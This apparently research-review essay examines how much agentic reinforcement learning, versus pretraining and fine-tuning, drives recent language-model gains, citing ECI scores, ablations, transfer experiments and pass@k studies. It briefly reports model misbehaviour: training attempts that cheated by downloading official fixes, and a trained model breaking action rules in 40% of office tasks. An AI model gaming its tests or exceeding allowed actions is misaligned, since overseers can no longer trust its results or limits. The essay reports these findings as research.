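Only an older edition of the ECI, with data up to December 2025, includes both Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They score 142.9 and 145.3, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Qwen3-Coder has about twice as many parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that its training used only a third of the compute. A model trained for agentic tasks can evidently reach a respectable general score without long reasoning. Because the models differ in size, data, compute and reasoning length, comparing them reveals almost nothing about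 how much agentic RL contributed to Qwen3-Coder's score.

Specialising further in code does not always raise the general score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, from June 2026, scored 150.5 on the ECI, compared with 151.0 for K2.6, released two months earlier. The ECI may give too little weight to what the newer model does better.

### Families that changed their base

Z.ai pretrained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. GLM-5 scored 146.2 in February 2026, 2.3 points above GLM-4.7, a difference within the margin of error. GLM-5.1 followed eight weeks later and scored 150.9, a gain of 4.7 points. Z.ai is unlikely to have pretrained another model in that time, so most of this gain probably came from further post-training.

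In both families, the new base brought a small improvement at first and a larger one after more training. Companies may release a new base before they have finished working out how to train it. Or a better base may let the same RL achieve more, in which case the gain comes from the base and RL together, not from post-training alone.

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reasoning RL, then agentic RL, then RL on general tasks. An ECI score after each stage would come close to measuring how much agentic RL contributed, but the index covers only the finished model. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 6.3 points above K2.6. That gain is even harder to divide between training stages because K3 was a new generation, and its pretraining and post-training probably both improved.

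Some updates raised scores very little. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 both include a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The Qwen 3.6 version came out seven weeks later and scored 1.1 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Further training therefore does not always produce gains as large as those at DeepSeek and Z.ai, and anyone who counts only the successful updates will overestimate its usual effect.

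Google is the main counterexample to the idea that frontier progress in 2025 required heavy RL. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that the share grew for Gemini 3 but remained small compared with other developers' shares. They credit Google's progress largely to larger-scale pretraining. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points higher on the ECI than the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and took the record in November 2025. The estimate comes from outside Google, and a small share of a very large compute budget can still support a lot of RL. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon did not exceed o1's, despite its higher ECI score, so Google's lighter post-training may have hurt performance more on long tasks than on general benchmarks.

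## Experiments that add or remove stages of training

Companies usually change several things between releases, so comparing models in the same family gives only weak evidence of what each stage of training contributed. A few teams working on smaller open models have come closer to a controlled test by adding or leaving out one kind of training data, or by measuring the same model before and after RL.

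### Reasoning data without tool use

Yandex, a Russian technology company, looked at whether a model that has learned to reason needs only some fine-tuning to become a good agent. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its Alice AI team describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team pretrained it on 17.5 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on harder material. In the first experiments, this included long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems but no records of tool use.

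The team gave Yandex's model and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model the same fine-tuning on agentic tasks. Yandex's model did much worse than Qwen on most agentic tests. When the team also trained it on tool-use records before fine-tuning, the gap narrowed substantially, and it matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. Some of these records came from synthetic environments in which an agent finds, creates and updates database entries. The team made others by converting ordinary multi-step texts into sequences of tool calls.

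Yandex gives no scores for this comparison. The initial gap is weak evidence because the two companies' models differ in many ways besides tool-use data. The narrowing of the gap is stronger evidence because Yandex was changing its own model, but Yandex doesn't say whether it held the total amount of training constant.

Learning from tool-use records also improved later RL. After identical fine-tuning, the model that had learned from these records trained more stably under RL and reached higher performance than the one that had not. Some of the apparent gain from RL can therefore depend on such records in earlier training.

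Yandex publishes scores from before and after the whole mid-training stage, which in the released model covers both reasoning and tool use. It gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning before the test. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, while the score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, rose by only 3.8 points. The tool-use records probably don't account for most of the 23-point gain on software repair, because when Yandex tested its software records separately, they added 3 points on one software evaluation and 7 on another. Long worked solutions probably produced much of the rest, so reasoning data seems to help an agent a great deal, though it isn't enough alone.

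### Agentic ability at five stages of pretraining

Researchers rarely test base models as agents, because most agent tests only suit models that follow instructions. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced ASAP, a method that presents the task as a log for the base model to continue. The log opens with three steps from another model's attempt, which may inspect relevant files but don't reveal the solution. The base model then writes a thought and a command, and the test software runs the command and adds the output to the log. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model submits without editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint.

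On 100 software problems, the base model of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when the log mixed ordinary text with a few tags. When a base model fails as an agent, the format may therefore be the only reason.

Qin and colleagues applied the method to their own 30-billion-parameter model (about 3 billion active) during its five stages of pretraining. The table gives the average share of SWE-bench Verified problems the model solved in a single attempt, starting from the end of the second stage.

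| Point in training | Training data | Text length in training | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | High-quality text, questions and instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.2% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | Agent trajectories added | 32,000 tokens | 23.0% |
| End of stage 3 | Same | 32,000 tokens | 27.3% |
| End of stage 4 | Trajectories continue | 128,000 tokens | 30.0% |
| End of stage 5 | Trajectories continue | 256,000 tokens | 30.7% |

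The score almost tripled during the third stage, before the model had received any SFT or RL. However, that stage introduced longer texts along with the trajectories, and an attempt at software repair can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. The researchers extended the stage 2 model's context window for the test, but it may still have handled long logs badly.

The last third of stage 3 is a somewhat cleaner comparison because the text length stayed the same. The model gained 4.4 points there, while its average on conventional benchmarks rose by only 0.1. But trajectories can't account for all of the 4.4 points, since the model had also gained 2.2 points in the last third of stage 1, when it was training on general text.

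In the logs, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97% during stage 2. At the end of that stage, only 36% of attempts produced an edit that the test software could apply, but this figure reached 64% by the end of stage 3. The model had therefore learned how to make valid tool calls from questions and instructions, and it became much better at producing edits that could be applied once trajectories and longer texts were added.

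Qin and colleagues also tested two generations of Qwen base models. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 7% of the problems and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 34%, although both have about 3 billion active parameters. A smaller Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 22%. The newer generation also scored higher on command-line tasks (27% against 14%) and web research (26% against 17%). Much of the improvement in small agents between these generations was therefore present before post-training, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from agent records.

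Finally, they compared base models with the finished versions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 34% as a base model and 49% when finished, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 38% and 74%. These gains include the effects of SFT and every kind of RL, and the finished models ran in ordinary agent software, so the differences only roughly measure what post-training added. The finished models were much better at recovering from mistakes. After a failed test, they made a valid new edit in about 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for the base models. MiMo's base model ended 35% of its attempts without any edit, compared with 2% for the finished version.

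### Competitive scores without RL

A base model trained on agent trajectories may need very little post-training to do well. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called 801-30B-A3B from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens, using the same architecture as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Agent trajectories made up 15% of the final 200 billion tokens, which is about 30 billion tokens, or roughly 330,000 trajectories at the average length of 91,000 tokens.

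The team then fine-tuned the model on 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% as many as in pretraining, and did no RL. Mathematics, science and code each supplied about 2 billion of these tokens, and instruction following the remaining 0.3 billion. The list contains no agent trajectories, so the model had probably learned most of its agentic skills before fine-tuning began.

The table compares the result with finished models of similar size. SWE-bench Pro contains harder software problems than SWE-bench Verified, CyberGym tests cybersecurity skills, and KernelBench tests the ability to write fast code for graphics processors.

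| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | CyberGym | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B, SFT only | 69.0% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 20.3% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.1% | 39.2% | 13.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.7% | 45.3% | 24.2% | 37.2% |
| Flint-40B (specialised in code) | 72.8% | 53.0% | 33.9% | 41.2% |

The 801 model has the highest average of the four scores, at 58.4%, with Flint second at 50.2%. Without KernelBench, Flint would be slightly ahead, by 53.2% to 52.0%. The 801 model is still competitive on every test in the table, even though it had no RL of its own.

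The scores are comparable only within one study. Cai and colleagues measured the finished Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 69% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas Qin and colleagues measured it at 49%, even though both ran it with the program SWE-agent. Cai and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps per problem, and other settings may also have differed. The 20-point gap is larger than many of the effects these experiments are meant to measure.

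A second test comes closer to isolating pretraining. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the base models of 801-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same examples from one field at a time and tracked how quickly each improved. After 30 steps, the 801 model scored 27% on SWE-bench Pro and Qwen3 scored zero. After 1,922 steps, the scores were 43% and 9%. Qwen3 gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning, so at that rate it would need roughly 4,000 times as many steps to reach 27%. The trend would not hold for that long, but the calculation shows how much fine-tuning can depend on the base model.

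On a test of calling software functions correctly, the two models scored much closer together, at 49% and 46%. The advantage was therefore largest on work that resembles the trajectories, most of which came from changes to real software projects. This suggests that the trajectories helped, but the two models' pretraining data also differed in many other ways. The team did not train a version of the 801 model without trajectories, which would have isolated their effect.

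### What RL adds after fine-tuning

To measure RL's contribution, researchers have to test a model once after SFT and again after RL. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, did this in *Klear-AgentForge*. They fine-tuned the base model of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 2.4 billion tokens of tool use and coding, including about 66,000 records of software repair. They then trained separate copies with RL on different kinds of task and merged the copies into one model.

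The table also includes τ-bench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. A second model plays the customer, and an attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly right.

| Test | Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.0% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| τ-bench, shop | 35.7% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
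| τ-bench, airline | 12.0% | 32.0% | 41.5% |

SFT accounts for 30.2 of the 32.4 points gained on software repair, or 93%. On τ-bench, it accounts for 91% of the gain on shop tasks and 68% on airline tasks. The τ-bench scores in the last column are for the merged model. Merging may have changed them slightly, since it lowered the software score from 40.4% to 39.4%.

RL may have contributed little to software repair partly because the team could use so little of it. After about 40 steps, the score on the training tasks jumped, but performance on held-out tasks began to fall. A longer or more stable run might have achieved more. Wang and colleagues also list another open model, SWE-Swiss-32B, at 36% after SFT and 45% after RL, a much larger difference. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained with SFT alone solved 55% of the problems, so at this scale a larger model helped far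 more than RL did.

Wang and colleagues also tried the same fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek. Almost all of its scores fell to zero because it thought for so long before each tool call that it ran out of tokens. This failure was more extreme than that of Yandex's model, and was probably due more to that particular combination of data than to reasoning in general. But it shows that reasoning training can interfere with acting if nothing teaches the model when to stop thinking.

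*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) comes closest to separating agentic RL from other RL. It describes a 3-billion-parameter model that went through SFT, then two rounds of RL on the overall quality of its replies, then reasoning RL and finally agentic RL. A separate model scored the replies higher for being correct, well formatted and properly finished, and lower for repetition. The table shows results on PinchBench-V2 (everyday assistant tasks with tools), LiveCodeBench-V6 (programming problems) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents).

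| Test | After SFT | After RL on reply quality | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench-V2 | 55.9% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| LiveCodeBench-V6 | 65.5% | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| AA-LCR | 50.0% | 57.0% | 58.7% |

On the assistant tasks, the model gained nearly 20 points from RL that did not train it to act, and nothing further from the reasoning and agentic RL that followed. The laboratory's explanation is that many of the agent's failures were unrelated to poor reasoning. The model repeated itself, produced malformed output or failed to stop, and any of these can ruin a long task. Someone who compared only the SFT model with the finished one might easily have credited the whole gain to agentic RL.

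Agentic RL did help elsewhere. On the laboratory's internal tool-use tasks, the score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0 during that stage, and the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%. Scores can fluctuate during training, so the lasting gain may have been smaller. The laboratory limited this stage to fairly easy tasks because a model of this size learned less from harder or longer ones. The finished model reached 64% on SWE-bench Verified, but the laboratory doesn't publish SWE-bench scores from before and after agentic RL.

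The order of training matters here too. In the last part of Nanbeige's SFT, 69% of the tokens the model learned to imitate came from agentic tasks. If the laboratory had gone straight to agentic RL, the same method might have produced a much larger gain.

### Agentic RL without fine-tuning first

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with agentic RL in five kinds of environment without first training it on examples of good attempts. Its scores rose by 33.65 points on average.

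The gains varied widely around this average. The score rose from 1.5 to 50.5 in a simulated science laboratory and from 42 to 91 in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. The gains were smaller on realistic websites (10% to 26%) and in web search (19% to 38%). Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated worlds' clear rules and feedback, which make it easier for an agent to find a successful approach by trial and error. Commercial agents mostly work on messier tasks, like the web-based ones, where RL achieved less.

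The training was also sensitive to how many turns the model could take. With a limit of ten turns from the start, the model improved quickly and then its performance collapsed. With a limit of five, it improved steadily but levelled off. The researchers got the best results by starting with a low limit and raising it as the model became more competent.

Xi and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence among these studies that agentic RL can produce a capable agent with no teacher to copy. But they did not fine-tune a second copy of the model on good attempts, so we can't tell whether imitation would have worked as well. Gains are also easier to make from a very low starting score. A model that scores 1.5 in a simulated laboratory may mostly need to learn which commands the simulator accepts.

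Alibaba's next generation of models achieved part of the same improvement. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without training it themselves, and it scored 74 on TextCraft, about two-thirds of the way from Qwen2.5-7B's score before RL to its score after. It made up a third of the difference on web search and a quarter on realistic websites. Better general training can apparently replace some agentic RL, at least on simple tasks, but less of it on realistic ones.

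### Inherited reinforcement learning

The strong results from SFT and mid-training are limited as evidence against agentic RL, because training on trajectories from RL-trained models may pass on the benefits of RL through distillation. The clearest case is the 801 model, whose developers generated most of its trajectories with open models, including DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS. DeepSeek has made agentic RL a regular part of its training since V3.2. Wang and colleagues say only that they used various strong language models. The agentic data that Yandex used before fine-tuning included trajectories from its own earlier RL runs.

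Klear-AgentForge suggests that the teacher matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues found that removing the software trajectories that had failed their tests made almost no difference. It should have helped if the student had learned mainly from the selection of successful attempts. The student seems to have learned more from how the teacher works, such as where it looks for a bug, when it runs the tests and how it responds to an error. Agentic RL may well have taught the teacher some of those habits.

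Training on selected attempts also resembles RL more than the label "no RL" suggests. If a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores 0 and there is no baseline, the failed attempts contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update. The update then only makes the successful attempts more likely, which is exactly what SFT on them does. The main difference is that in RL the model learns from its own attempts and makes new ones after each update, so training can address its current mistakes.

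Cai and colleagues used nearly everything else that agentic RL requires. They turned 220,000 proposed code changes into executable tasks with tests, generated about 2 million attempts, and kept the 1.1 million that passed their checks. They also had to catch attempts that cheated, such as by downloading the official fix. A developer that uses their method avoids the instability of RL but still needs environments and reliable scoring.

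Yandex made some of its agent records by using a language model to convert existing descriptions of multi-step work, so these records don't depend on an agent trained with RL. Yandex doesn't report how much the converted texts contributed on their own. If they worked as well as real trajectories, the case that modern agents depend indirectly on agentic RL would be considerably weaker.

A direct test would use two teacher models built from the same base model, one with agentic RL and one without. Both would attempt the same tasks, and researchers would fine-tune two identical student models, one on each teacher's successful attempts, using the same number of attempts for each. If the students performed equally well, the teacher's RL would have contributed nothing important to its student. The tasks would need to be chosen carefully, because the teacher with RL would presumably solve harder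 ones, and using only tasks that both teachers can solve would remove much of what RL had added.

### From small models to the frontier

The models in these studies have between 3 billion and 80 billion parameters in total, but most of the evidence comes from models that use only 3 to 8 billion per token. The Yandex model, the 801 model and the one that Qin and colleagues followed through pretraining each use about 3 billion.

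They are also small in training compute. A common approximation multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and by 6. For the 801 model this gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11.8 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²³ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use almost 500 times as much compute as the 801 model's pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the RL for DeepSeek-R1 alone used 6 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times as many as the 801 model's pretraining.

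The finding most likely to carry over to frontier models is that including agent records in earlier training produces a better agent. Several independent projects found some form of this effect, and nothing about the mechanism seems specific to small models. Large developers also have an obvious reason to reuse their agents' logs. Findings about how much of the improvement comes from SFT and how much from RL are much less likely to carry over.

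Supervised fine-tuning could supply 93% of the gain for an 8-billion-parameter model but a much smaller share for the first model to reach a new level, partly because a small model can copy a stronger one, while a frontier developer often has no stronger model to copy. The developer can use trajectories from its own previous model or from specialists that it has trained with RL, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. To surpass those models, it needs another source of better attempts, and RL is the most obvious one.

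Small models also gain less from RL on difficult tasks, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. This may be why Nanbeige's developers got better results from easy tasks. A larger model succeeds often enough to learn from harder tasks, so RL may improve it more. But a better model may also learn more from each example it imitates, and the studies don't show which effect grows faster with size.

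A frontier developer could answer much of this without another training run. It presumably still has the checkpoints it saved after SFT, after reasoning RL and after agentic RL, and could publish their scores on the same tests, as Nanbeige's developers partly did.

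## Whether agentic training improves performance on other tasks

Companies train agents in particular environments, but the ECI combines many benchmarks, many of which ask for a single answer. Agentic RL can therefore explain broad progress only if its gains extend beyond the training environments. Training on spreadsheet tasks, for example, might improve performance on other agentic tasks, such as software repair, or on single-answer questions like those in GPQA Diamond. There is much more evidence about the first kind of transfer than the second.

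### From office work to software

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), the training-data supplier Surge AI tested whether training a model on office work improves its software engineering. The company started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active per token. The 363 training tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsing, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns with tools. A program checks the final files against several criteria.

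| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | The same kind of office work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

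The gain on SWE-bench Pro is about 42 of 731 problems, which is more than chance would usually produce. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks. The team trained the model once and reported no confidence intervals.

The team used no tasks or graders from the outside benchmarks in training, and scores on those benchmarks didn't influence the reward, the settings or the choice of checkpoint. But the team had considered Toolathlon results when it chose the base model, and its environments reuse some of Toolathlon's tools. The training tasks also include command-line work, so software tasks were not entirely new to the model.

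A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The original model rarely solved the training tasks, so the team first fine-tuned it on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then applied RL to the same tasks. The team published no scores for the model after fine-tuning but before RL. The model may have learned much of its new behaviour by imitating Kimi K2.6.

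After training, the model's behaviour changed in ways that would help with software. On SWE-bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its edits added 112 lines on average, down from 416. One problem required the software to preserve certain characters, but an old test expected the opposite. The original model changed the code back to satisfy the old test, while the trained model identified the test as out of date. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers the hypothesis that long tasks of any kind train a model to keep track of its goals and check its results.

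Part of the gain may come simply from the model learning not to give up early, which raises scores on almost any agentic test. During RL, an attempt that met less than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 for calling tools, finishing normally and using several different tools. The team didn't train a version without this partial credit.

### A simulated support desk

Corecraft, another Surge AI project, comes closer to isolating the effect of RL. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 with GRPO, and *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT* describes no fine-tuning before it. The model handled support requests for a fictional seller of computer parts, using 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. For example, it might have to find that a customer's computer case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommend a replacement and work out the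 new total. A language model then scored the response against criteria written by experts.

After one pass through the training tasks, the score on held-out requests rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The score on the retail part of τ²-Bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, but those tasks, like the training tasks, are customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is a more demanding test of transfer, since its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The average Toolathlon score over three runs rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The trained model also took more turns per Toolathlon task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, so some of this gain came with extra inference compute.

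The team attributes the transfer to the environment's realism and variety. The results can't confirm this explanation because the team didn't train on a simpler environment for comparison.

### Gains and losses between environments

Academic experiments that train a model in one environment and test it in several others have found much less transfer, and some serious losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train copies of two small Qwen2.5 models, each copy in one of five environments, and tested every copy in all five. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others.

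These averages include large gains and large losses. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the original model scored 29. Training on search questions raised this to 47, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training instead in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

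Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, ran a similar experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how much each score differed from the original model's, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Household tasks | Databases | Knowledge graphs | Operating system | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | +81.0 | +1.3 | −13.0 | +7.7 | −1.7 |
| Databases | −8.5 | +25.5 | −9.1 | +17.1 | −1.6 |
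| Knowledge graphs | −4.1 | +9.2 | +36.9 | +14.3 | +1.9 |
| Operating system | −3.0 | +9.8 | −10.0 | +13.8 | +4.4 |
| Web shopping | −8.7 | +9.5 | −4.6 | +14.1 | +42.7 |
| All five | +82.8 | +23.8 | +37.5 | +17.6 | +40.9 |

The models trained on one task gained an average of 40 points on it. Of their 20 scores on other tasks, ten rose and ten fell, with an average gain of about 1 point.

Training on all five tasks together avoided the losses. The resulting model averaged 67.7%, compared with 67.8% for the best specialist on each task. This shows that one model can learn several tasks, but not that skills transfer between tasks, because the model was trained on all five. A 32-billion-parameter version trained the same way gained 3.0 points on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL-v3, a function-calling test it had not been trained on. On the test's two single-turn parts, it lost 0.2 points on one and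 gained 1.9 on the other.

The choice of environments also mattered in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on artificial tool-use tasks alone substantially improved scores on three outside benchmarks of tool use, including τ²-Bench, while RL limited to code and search did not.

Frontier developers train on far more environments than these studies did, so their agents could improve at many kinds of work even if training on one kind helps little with the others. In that case, the breadth of progress would depend on how many kinds of environment developers can build.

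### Mathematics, science and knowledge questions

Few studies test models on single-answer questions before and after agentic RL. Among those that do, *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports the largest gain. It describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with agentic RL only on mathematics problems, with a tool for running code. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, although it had trained on no science questions.

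However, each training problem had a single answer, and the model had not learned to reason at length before RL. DeepSeek-R1's single-turn training also raised its GPQA score, so the ability to run code may have contributed little to the gain.

Software repair is a better test because it has less in common with exam questions. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, reports that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved mathematics and general reasoning, though its text doesn't give the size of the gains.

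Other results in the same report make it less likely that agentic training has a large effect on science questions. Xiaomi trained several specialist models, including a coding agent, and used them to teach a single model. For GPQA Diamond and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the best available teacher was the student model itself, before this teaching. So the coding agent apparently didn't beat the student on either test, unless Xiaomi left the agent out of the comparison. DeepSeek's GPQA score also stayed almost the same from the May 2025 version of R1 to V3.2-Exp, while its models became much better at repairing software as agents.

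Agentic training can also lower performance on other tasks. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Training the model to imitate expert actions lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, by 6.9 points, while imitation followed by RL left its science and mathematics scores roughly where they had started. The loss therefore came from imitation, and RL seems to have reversed it without improving on the original scores.

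The version with the best average on the two tests had been trained to judge which of two household actions was better, explaining its reasoning before it chose. This training was single-turn RL, although its examples came from an agent's work.

Transfer from reasoning training to agentic tasks also looks unreliable. *M2A* (2026) cites earlier studies in which RL across several reasoning subjects didn't reliably improve agents, and in which reasoning and tool use interfered with each other when researchers trained them together. Reasoning RL also helped much more on some single-answer tests than on others, so uneven transfer isn't unique to agents.

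### Better work or better handling of tools

Some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to handle tools and formats. A model that learns to make valid function calls and submit answers in the right format will score higher on many agentic tests, even if it hasn't improved at the underlying tasks.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on web shopping raised operating-system scores by 14.1 points, slightly more than the 13.8 points from training on operating-system tasks. Shopping tasks teach a model very little about operating systems, so the gain probably came from something the tasks share, such as the format of function calls. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model could not produce valid calls in the household tests without a worked example.

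A study of charts separates tool use from the underlying skill more directly. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained copies of an open Nvidia model with RL alone, each on a different set of Surge AI tasks. One copy practised reading values from professional charts, with tools for running code and enlarging parts of the image. These are its scores on Chartography, a benchmark of similar questions:

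| | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 39.4% | 50.6% | +11.2 |
| Without tools | 15.9% | 16.1% | +0.2 |

Tools raised the model's score by 23.5 points before training and by 34.5 points afterwards. Without tools, the model had hardly improved at reading charts, and its scores on two other image tests changed by less than half a point. In a second run of the benchmark, the share of attempts in which it wrote no code to measure the chart fell from 39% to 12%, so it had learned more than a format. Measuring instead of guessing is useful, but it raises scores only where a model has tools.

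The copy trained on software gives mixed evidence. It gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness it had used during training, but only 1.6 points in an unfamiliar one. The 4.7-point difference between these gains has a margin of error of roughly 5.6 points, so chance could explain it. The copy also gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but lost 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. It used the same harness for both, so better handling of that harness can't fully explain these results.

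Some results suggest that models learn more than formats. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks after RL on 1,700 coding tasks. Two of these benchmarks used unfamiliar harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, though the first figure comes from another organisation's test. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete software systems, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. All six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so this is strong evidence of transfer between similar tasks but not of transfer to other subjects.

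Mehta and Chen also found that training transferred to unfamiliar tools. A copy of the model trained only to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, where a model must complete office tasks through simulated business services. The original model often acted without looking for the relevant instructions, and in 72% of tasks it never opened the email inbox or the chat service. After training, that share fell to 57%. In one task, the original model converted invoices using exchange rates it remembered, while the trained copy found the dated rates in a spreadsheet.

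The copy of the model trained on documents broke at least one rule in 40% of tasks, up from 35% before training. Another copy, trained on office tasks that penalised forbidden changes, gained 12.7 points on AutomationBench and broke rules less often than before. Training on documents, which carried no such penalties, taught the model to look for information but not to respect limits on its actions.

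## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable

When RL raises a model's score, the model may have learned to do something new, or it may succeed more often at things it could already do occasionally. Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining created is close to the second account. Researchers first tested the two accounts on mathematics and code problems that a model answers in one reply, and in 2026 they began testing them on tasks in which the model uses tools.

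### The pass@k test

The usual test gives a model many attempts at the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.95^64, or about 4%. If RL raises the success rate to 80%, the trained model is sixteen times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the two models are almost equally likely to succeed at least once in 64. In this case RL has made an existing ability reliable. If the base model still failed after hundreds of attempts and the trained model succeeded, RL would seem to have created a new one.

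A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle a base model could produce any solution given enough attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard RL can't reach outputs that had zero probability at the start, but that how much this matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. In practice, the test is whether the base model finds a solution within a realistic number of attempts.

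### Problems answered in one reply

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and usually passed them. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's scores at successive stages of RL, measured on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

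| Point in training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's first-attempt score almost tripled, but it could no longer solve about 43 of the problems it could previously solve within 256 attempts. In another comparison, an RL-trained model solved 19 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, and its base model solved all of those and four more.

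With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They saw the same pattern on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

RL can narrow a model's range because it reinforces whatever already works. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. RL raises the first success rate to 95%, but it also makes the approach that the second problem needs less common, so the second rate falls to 0.5%. The average first-attempt score rises from 27.5% to about 48%, while the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 98% to 64%.

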